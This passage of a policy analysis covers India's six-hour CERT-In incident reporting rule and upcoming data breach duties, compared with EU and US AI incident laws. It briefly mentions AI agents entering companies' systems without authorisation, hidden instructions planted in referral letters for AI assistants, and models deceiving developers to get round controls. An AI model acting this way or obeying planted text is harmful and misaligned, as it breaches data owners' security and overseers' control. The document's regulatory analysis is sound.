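- tell each affected customer "without delay" what happened, what the likely consequences are, what the bank is doing about it and how customers can protect themselves;
- send the Data Protection Board, the new regulator, a first description, also without delay;
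- send the Board a detailed account within 72 hours, covering the cause, any findings about who was responsible, the remedies and the notices to customers.

The Board can allow more time for the detailed account if the bank asks in writing. The Act's definition of a breach includes accidental disclosure, and neither the definition nor rule 7 sets a minimum number of people or level of harm. The bank would therefore have to report showing one customer's balance to another, even by accident.

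None of this is in force as of December 2026. The provisions setting up the Board took effect in November 2025. Those on registering consent managers, companies that help people manage permissions to use their data, took effect a year later. Rule 7 starts eighteen months after the Rules' publication. Rijo (2026), in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*, gives the date as 13 May 2027, while the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, in *Enforcement of the DPDP Act and notification of the DPDP Rules*, gives 14 May. The notification is dated 13 November 2025, but the government says it was issued on 14 November. MeitY treated the consent manager provisions as starting on 13 November 2026, which supports the earlier date.

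Press Information Bureau's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025) can give a different impression because it calls the notification the "full operationalisation" of the Act, though it then describes an eighteen-month period for phased compliance. Takshashila Institution's *MeitY considers reducing DPDPA compliance timelines* (2026) reports that MeitY proposed shortening some of the waiting periods in January 2026. MeitY proposed immediate effect for provisions on government requests for information, transfers of data abroad and exemptions from the Act, but not for rule 7.

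The Board may not be ready either. It still had no chairperson or members on 14 November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026), although MeitY had invited applications in May.

Once the duty starts, failing to notify the Board or the people affected carries a maximum penalty of ₹200 crore (2 billion rupees), which is 200 times the maximum fine under section 70B(7) of the Information Technology Act for missing CERT-In's deadline. The DPDP Act has no prison term, however.

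A bank will also have to keep logs for longer. Rule 6 of the DPDP Rules, which starts on the same day as rule 7, requires logs needed to detect and investigate unauthorised access to be kept for a year, whereas CERT-In requires 180 days. The one-year rule may cover chatbot logs that the bank can now delete after six months.

### One leak and its reports

In the chatbot leak described earlier, the supplier's warning reached the bank at 19:00 and the bank's own alert came at 22:10. Suppose this happened on a Monday in December 2026. The table lists the reports in the order they fall due, with the NCIIPC report last because it has no fixed hour.

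| Recipient | Due | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| CERT-In | Tuesday, 01:00 | None |
| RBI, through DAKSH | Tuesday, 01:00, or 04:10 if "detection" means the bank's own alert | None |
| SEBI | Tuesday, 01:00, if the email made clear that SEBI-regulated business was affected | The leak affects business that SEBI regulates |
| Stock exchanges | Tuesday, 07:00, or 19:00 if the event originated outside the bank | The bank is listed and the leak is material |
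| SEBI's quarterly governance report | After the end of the quarter | The bank is listed |
| NCIIPC | As set out in the bank's crisis plan | The incident affects a protected system |

The RBI's word "detection" is open to some argument, because the supplier detected the leak before the bank did. But the RBI also requires banks to give vendors a way to report incidents. A bank that ignored a clear warning from a vendor would struggle to argue that it had detected nothing, so the bank should send both reports by 01:00.

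The bank's duty to inform NCIIPC depends on how the chatbot is connected. If the chatbot reads records directly from a core banking system designated as protected, the leak probably affects that system. If it reads from a separate copy, the protected system may be unaffected.

If the same leak happened after mid-May 2027, the bank would also have to inform the Board and the affected customers without delay. A detailed account would be due to the Board within 72 hours, by 19:00 on Thursday. Telling customers may be the hardest part, because the 72 hours don't apply to it and the bank must first work out from the chatbot's logs whose records the chatbot displayed. Rule 7 requires information "to the best of its knowledge", which suggests that the bank should warn the customers it can identify and keep looking for the rest.

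### Four foreign rules

The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act contain reporting duties specifically for AI. The EU's NIS2 Directive is a general cybersecurity law and is closer to CERT-In's 2022 Directions. The table gives the main terms.

| Rule | What counts | Who reports | When the clock starts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | Providers of high-risk AI systems | On becoming aware of the incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
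| NIS2, Article 23 | Incidents that cause or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | Essential and important entities in listed sectors | On becoming aware of a significant incident | 24 hours for an early warning; 72 hours for a fuller notification |
| California SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that causes injury | Developers of frontier models | On discovering the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
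| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | Developers of frontier models | On determining that an incident has occurred | 72 hours |

The AI Act's deadlines are maximums, and a provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. It may send an incomplete report first. The report goes to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. "High-risk" systems include those that decide on loans, screen job applicants or act as safety components in certain products, but usually not ordinary customer-service chatbots.

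This duty was due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to move the start to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. On that timetable, Article 73 has no practical effect for these systems in December 2026, because the rules that classify them as high-risk do not yet apply.

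Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets fixed deadlines for these reports, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights.

NIS2 binds companies through the laws each EU country passes to implement it. It mainly covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health care, transport and digital infrastructure. They report to the national incident response team or another designated authority. A final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

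California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that excludes nearly all companies that only use AI. Critical safety incidents also include the theft of model weights if it leads to death or injury, harm from a "catastrophic risk", and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over a billion dollars in damage. Developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. In the 24-hour cases they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police.

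New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended it in early 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, but kept its shorter reporting limit of 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports.

### Security deadlines and harm deadlines

India's six-hour deadline is much shorter than the usual deadlines in the three foreign AI laws. The Indian rule covers security incidents and applies to any company that deploys an AI system, while the foreign laws mostly cover serious harm and place the main duty on whoever built the system.

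In the October incidents, AI developers' agents entered Indian companies' systems. Each company had to report to CERT-In within six hours of learning that an agent had read its records. If one of the developers was in California, SB 53 would probably not have required it to report the same event, because CERT-In described no deaths, injuries or catastrophic risk.

CERT-In's rule does not clearly cover a biased lending model, since nobody has breached a system's security. Under the AI Act, however, a lender's model that unlawfully rejected applicants because of their ethnic origin could cause a serious incident. Once the Act's reporting duty applies, the model's provider would have 15 days to report such an incident.

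But part of the contrast comes from comparing a cybersecurity rule with AI laws. NIS2's 24-hour deadline is a fairer comparison with India's six hours, and EU banks can have even less time than Indian ones once they classify an incident as major. A separate law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, requires them to send a first notification within four hours of that classification, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of the incident. They can take time to classify it, whereas CERT-In's six hours start when the incident is noticed.

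Some of these rules cover both developers and deployers. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and the authorities, although this duty is part of the postponed high-risk rules. In India, the 2022 Directions cover companies that build models and those that use them. California's law and the EU code of practice both include theft of model weights, so the foreign rules cover some security incidents too. CERT-In's severity conditions include threats to human safety.

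The foreign AI laws would add little for the bank's chatbot, because the leak would not normally meet the AI Act's definition of a serious incident in a high-risk system and would not be a critical safety incident in California or New York. A bank in the EU would instead report a major leak under the financial-sector law. It would also have 72 hours to notify the privacy regulator under the General Data Protection Regulation, unless the leak was unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk, an exception that India's rule 7 lacks.

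## How firms have responded and whether six hours is workable

A month after CERT-In issued the November guidelines, no company, trade association, auditor, law firm or digital rights group is known to have responded. Business Standard quoted only the agency. Some organisations may have written to CERT-In privately or published comments that drew little attention.

In 2022, by contrast, the first industry letter reached CERT-In within about a week of the Directions. Companies may have less reason to object this time, because the guidelines carry no reported penalty and the six-hour limit is four years old. They may still find the limit unworkable. Their detailed objections date from 2022, and CERT-In has never resolved most of them in the text of the Directions.

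### The dispute over the 2022 Directions

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a US-based association whose members include Google, IBM and Cisco, wrote to the head of CERT-In on 5 May 2022. According to The Hindu's *Global tech industry body seeks revision in India's directive* (2022), ITI asked for 72 hours to report incidents instead of six, a later start and a wider consultation. It objected to reporting probes and scans, which happen every day, and warned that storing logs for 180 days would attract attackers.

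CERT-In published its FAQs thirteen days later. CERT-In (2022) responded that it had drafted the Directions after talking to industry and government organisations, and had held another round of consultation in March. It kept the six-hour deadline but accepted incomplete first reports and added the severity conditions.

This did not satisfy the associations. On 26 May, eleven of them sent CERT-In a joint letter, according to Security Today's *New cyber security rule to make doing business in India tougher*. *CERT-In's Requirements May Make it Difficult to do Business in India* (Rekhi, 2022) lists ITI, the US Chamber of Commerce, techUK, Digital Europe and the Bank Policy Institute among the signatories. They asked for a "feasible incident reporting timeline" of at least 72 hours. *Lobby Groups Write to Govt, say CERT-In Directions Will Make it Difficult* (Sur, 2022) also quotes their complaint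 of a "disjointed approach to cybersecurity across jurisdictions". Most of the signatories represent multinationals, for which a single deadline in every country would be cheaper than a separate procedure for India.

One signatory, the software industry association BSA, sent its own letter four days later (BSA, 2022). BSA, whose members include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Salesforce, welcomed the idea of limiting the six-hour deadline to serious incidents, but pointed out that companies could not rely on FAQs that were not legally binding. It asked CERT-In to write the answers into the Directions, define "severe" and "large-scale", and pause the Directions until it had done so.

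CERT-In didn't pause the rules, except by giving small firms an extension to 25 September. The extension also covered some of the duties to collect and check customer records, according to NASSCOM (2022), India's main technology industry association.

On the day the extension ended, NASSCOM and the Data Security Council of India (DSCI) wrote to CERT-In about the remaining problems. According to their published summary, they wanted the Directions to state that the six-hour limit applied only to the serious categories in the FAQs, and companies to be able to set their own policies on when they had "noticed" an incident. They no longer asked for 72 hours. By then, Indian industry, or at least its main associations, seems to have accepted six hours for serious incidents.

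NASSCOM also described a commercial problem for Indian firms with clients abroad, whose lawyers check that suppliers obey the law. A supplier that followed the FAQs could tell a client that it complied, but the client could read the stricter Directions and doubt it. The client would have had even less reason to rely on points that CERT-In had explained to the industry in discussions.

In November 2022, the lawyers Majumdar, Gaur and Gokhale suggested in Nishith Desai Associates' *CERT-In Direction needs revisiting* that the ministry consider withdrawing the order and amending the existing law instead. They noted that a challenge was already before the Delhi High Court, on grounds including that CERT-In had exceeded its powers and violated users' privacy. But the challenge concerned customer records kept by virtual private network providers, not the six-hour limit.

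The table shows what the industry obtained in 2022.

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| 72 hours to report | The limit stayed at six hours, but CERT-In accepts an incomplete first report |
| Six hours for serious incidents only | Granted in the FAQs, not in the Directions |
| Freedom to store logs abroad | Granted in one FAQ answer, not in the Directions |
| A later start | About three more months for small firms and for some customer-record duties |
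| No separate duty for suppliers of the affected business | Not granted |

### Reactions to CERT-In's AI documents in 2026

Most comments on CERT-In's other AI-related documents of 2026 came from law firms and security companies, which can gain business from new cybersecurity expectations. None of the comments is about the November guidelines.

Khaitan & Co advised clients to treat the May blueprint as a sign of what regulators would come to expect. A commentary on Mondaq highlighted the blueprint's repair deadlines. CERT-In recommends a limit of 12 hours for fixing or mitigating flaws that attackers are already exploiting in internet-facing systems, and a day for other critical flaws exposed to the outside. Many companies would find this harder than sending a short incident report within six hours, because a rushed repair can break the system.

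Sunil Sharma, who runs sales in India for the security firm Sophos, supported the June guidelines for technology suppliers. "Attackers are not waiting for vendors to get their house in order," he said, according to Visit in Rajasthan's *CERT-In calls for AI-assisted security testing, faster patches*. Sophos sells protection against such attacks, but as a software supplier it would also have to meet the guidelines.

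In October, after CERT-In's advisory on AI agents, Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026) quoted four executives. Three of them work for security vendors:

- Rajesh Chhabra of Acronis said that an agent using a leaked credential could reach business data without setting off an alarm.
- Ganesh Iyer of Trellix advised companies buying AI-based defences to demand evidence that the product could detect the misuse of a valid credential.
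- Sharma of Sophos recommended giving each agent its own identity and as little access as possible, and rehearsing the response to an incident at 2 am.

The fourth, Atul Arya of the digital services firm Blackstraw, said that agents could act freely on low-risk tasks that are easy to undo, but that a person should stay involved in anything consequential or irreversible.

The vendors' advice favours the kinds of products they sell, though Iyer's test would also expose a weak product. None of the four is quoted on the six-hour limit. Sharma's suggestion is the most relevant to the limit, because a company that has never practised at night may spend much of the six hours finding the right people.

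### Early warning and premature reports

CERT-In's main argument for speed is that one incident can affect many organisations. It wrote in the FAQs that it needs to track incidents to find the links between them. If two hospitals report on the same night that someone has planted hidden instructions in referral letters, the agency can warn a third before its AI assistant reads such a letter. It can pass on these warnings through its automated platform for exchanging threat information, described in PIB's *CERT-In* (2026).

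BSA replied that reports written within six hours are likely to be poor. In its experience, for the first 24 to 72 hours after discovering a possible incident, a company often doesn't know which systems or people are affected. A six-hour report might contain little beyond the fact that something happened, and a wrong guess in it could mislead CERT-In at a critical moment.

Which side is right depends on what the company knows after six hours. A report that includes the hidden text from the referral letter is useful even if nobody knows who wrote the text, but a report that an assistant has given some odd answers is much less useful. AI incidents may often begin with only odd answers to report, because a model can respond differently to the same question and staff may be unable to reproduce the fault.

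BSA's alternative has a weakness too. Its heading proposes 72 hours "after discovery", but its text starts the count only once the company has confirmed both the incident and its severity. A company that took four days to confirm both could report a week after the first alarm. Some victims of the criminal campaign that CERT-In described in October were attacked again within days, so under this proposal the agency might not have heard about the first attack until after the second.

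A 72-hour limit from the first notice would avoid much of this delay and give companies time to check their facts, but reports would still come too late to warn others about an attack that spreads overnight. Six hours is too short to explain most AI incidents, but it is usually long enough to report that one may have happened, if CERT-In treats early mistakes as normal.

### The cost of a partial report

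BSA also argued that reporting takes scarce staff away from investigating and containing an attack. CERT-In accepts partial reports, which answers much of this objection.

Deciding whether an event is reportable is harder than writing the few sentences needed to report it. According to a commentary on Mondaq, detecting a breach and establishing its extent are often complex. After a firm reports, CERT-In may send questions while engineers are still trying to stop the attack.

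A large company can assign the reporting to someone who isn't repairing the system, so six hours should be manageable for most incidents it recognises as such.

Two of the requests from NASSCOM and DSCI would help and would take CERT-In little effort. The two organisations asked CERT-In to accept a shared email address for a company's point of contact, so that several people could read and answer its messages. They also asked it to clarify the role, because some companies feared that the person named would be personally liable for breaches of the Directions. An employee with that fear would have good reason to wait for a lawyer before sending anything.

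### Small firms

Hindustan Times reported that the rules treat small firms the same as larger ones, which makes sense if the requirements are meant to depend on potential harm. But a startup may have only one engineer who understands its model, and that person would have to stop the attack, write the report and answer CERT-In's questions.

NASSCOM and DSCI expected the practical problems of the 2022 Directions to be worse for smaller businesses, and the official quoted by Business Standard in October 2026 still found them poorly prepared. A firm that has never changed its default passwords probably has no monitoring to detect intrusions, so a longer deadline would not help it much.

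Outside help would do more. CERT-In oversees specialised response teams for finance, power and telecoms, and India's states have their own. It also ran 122 exercises in 2025 for about 1,570 organisations, according to PIB. The participants came from sectors such as defence, space, banking and energy. They are a tiny fraction of the businesses the six-hour duty covers, and are unlikely to have included a ten-person software startup.

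The 2024 framework from SEBI, the securities regulator, lets smaller institutions share a security operations centre, where a common team watches their systems. The centre could watch for intrusions at night and draft the first report. A small firm would still have the same legal duty as a large one, but wouldn't need its own night shift. A centre for AI systems would need access to prompts and model logs as well as network traffic, which some customers might not want to share.

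CERT-In could also ask a small firm for a two-line notice within six hours and leave the technical questions until the next working day, unless other organisations were in immediate danger. The FAQs already allow most of this.

### The risk of too many reports

ITI somewhat overstated its complaint about scans, because Annexure I covers only the probing of critical networks and systems. But critical networks are scanned constantly too, and ITI doubted that anyone would follow up on so many minor reports.

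BSA gave the example of an employee who emails a file to the wrong colleague. This may be a "data breach" under the FAQs, even though nobody outside the company has seen the file and the risk is low. AI assistants could make such cases more common. An assistant that searches a company's documents may show a salary list to an employee who shouldn't see it, and the company may discover hundreds of similar answers when it checks the logs.

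A legal commentary on Mondaq read the severity conditions as only extending the deadline for minor incidents. If that is right, the conditions would not prevent a flood of reports to CERT-In. The extra time would help companies, which could finish urgent work first and then report minor incidents in batches. It would help CERT-In less, unless the agency could sort the reports automatically.

BSA wanted to reduce duplicate reports by requiring them only from the affected, customer-facing business. Its members include cloud providers, which would benefit from this, but BSA reasonably argued that a provider often can't tell how serious an incident is for a customer. The provider may see that an unknown program has read a storage folder, but not whether the folder held medical records.

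The AI developers noticed the October incidents when the affected organisations did not, which shows the risk of relying on the affected business to report. The developers were not necessarily those organisations' suppliers, so BSA's proposal might not have covered them. Even so, CERT-In would have learned less if only the victims had been expected to report. Duplicate reports are a nuisance, but software can match them if each includes the same incident reference, which a supplier could give its customer with the first warning.

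A written threshold for reporting AI incidents would probably do more to limit the number of reports than a longer deadline. CERT-In could require a report within six hours when outsiders obtain personal data, an agent gains unauthorised access, or someone tampers with a model in use. It could accept a monthly summary of harmless attempts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards. NASSCOM and DSCI asked for a similar distinction in 2022, though not specifically for AI.

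### What the figures show

CERT-In handled over 2.944 million incidents in 2025, or about 8,000 a day, according to PIB. This total is weak support for the argument that the agency already has too many reports, because PIB doesn't state how many of the incidents organisations reported and how many CERT-In found through its own monitoring. The agency also tracks infected computers and phones across the country, which could produce very large numbers without any organisation filing a report.

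Nor does the total show how many reports were late or missing, or how many of the incidents involved AI.

It would be more useful to know how long companies usually take to report an incident after noticing it, and how many warnings to other organisations began with such a report. PIB doesn't explain what prompted the alerts that CERT-In issued in 2025. If many began with early reports from companies, the case for six hours would be much stronger.

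The available survey evidence is also indirect. In 2025 DSCI and Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, asked organisations about using AI in their cybersecurity operations. Nearly 79 per cent of respondents planned to integrate it and only about 8 per cent said they had fully integrated it, according to Ajay Tyagi and Basu Chandola's October 2026 column in Business Standard. They do not give the number of respondents or the kinds of organisation surveyed.

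Tyagi and Chandola cite the gap as a sign of uneven preparedness, but it shows only that few respondents had fully adopted one kind of tool, not that they were unable to report on time. A company with good logs and a staffed telephone could meet the deadline without AI. A company with an advanced detection system could still miss it if nobody was authorised to contact CERT-In.

### The case for resilience

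Tyagi and Chandola's column, written a week before the November guidelines, challenges the reliance on audits. They argue that AI helps attackers find and exploit ordinary weaknesses faster, so periodic audits, vulnerability assessments and scheduled repairs may no longer be enough. They say regulators should put more emphasis on operational resilience, meaning an organisation's ability to keep working through an attack and recover from it.

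Their best evidence is the case of eMudhra, the certificate company whose weak keys prompted one of CERT-In's October warnings. An independent researcher, who eMudhra says may have used AI, found weak keys associated with eight of its intermediate certificates, which a certifying authority uses to issue certificates to websites. Independent auditors had examined the company and missed the weakness. Major browser providers blocked the affected certificates after the weakness became known.

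This shows that an audit can miss a serious flaw, but it doesn't show that more frequent audits would have found it. An auditor who never tests how a company generates its keys will miss the weakness no matter how often they audit.

Tyagi and Chandola would build on existing sector regulators instead of creating a separate system for AI. They point to the Reserve Bank of India, which makes boards responsible for technology risks and business continuity, and to SEBI, which scores firms on an index of 23 weighted measures. SEBI has also set up a task force on advanced AI tools that find vulnerabilities. A regulator can compare index scores from year to year, but a firm can also learn to improve its score without becoming much safer.

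Their first priority is for sector regulators to require cybersecurity assessments of AI systems in critical sectors, both before deployment and after significant updates. This timing suits AI better than a fixed annual date. If a bank's supplier replaces the model behind a chatbot in February, an audit from January may no longer describe how the chatbot handles an attack. But the regulators would need to define a significant update, since suppliers can change models often and fully assessing every small change would be impractical.

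CERT-In recommended continuous monitoring in its May blueprint and again in its November guidelines, so its disagreement with Tyagi and Chandola is mostly about emphasis. Tyagi and Chandola don't propose abolishing the six-hour rule, which they describe as part of India's established cybersecurity system.
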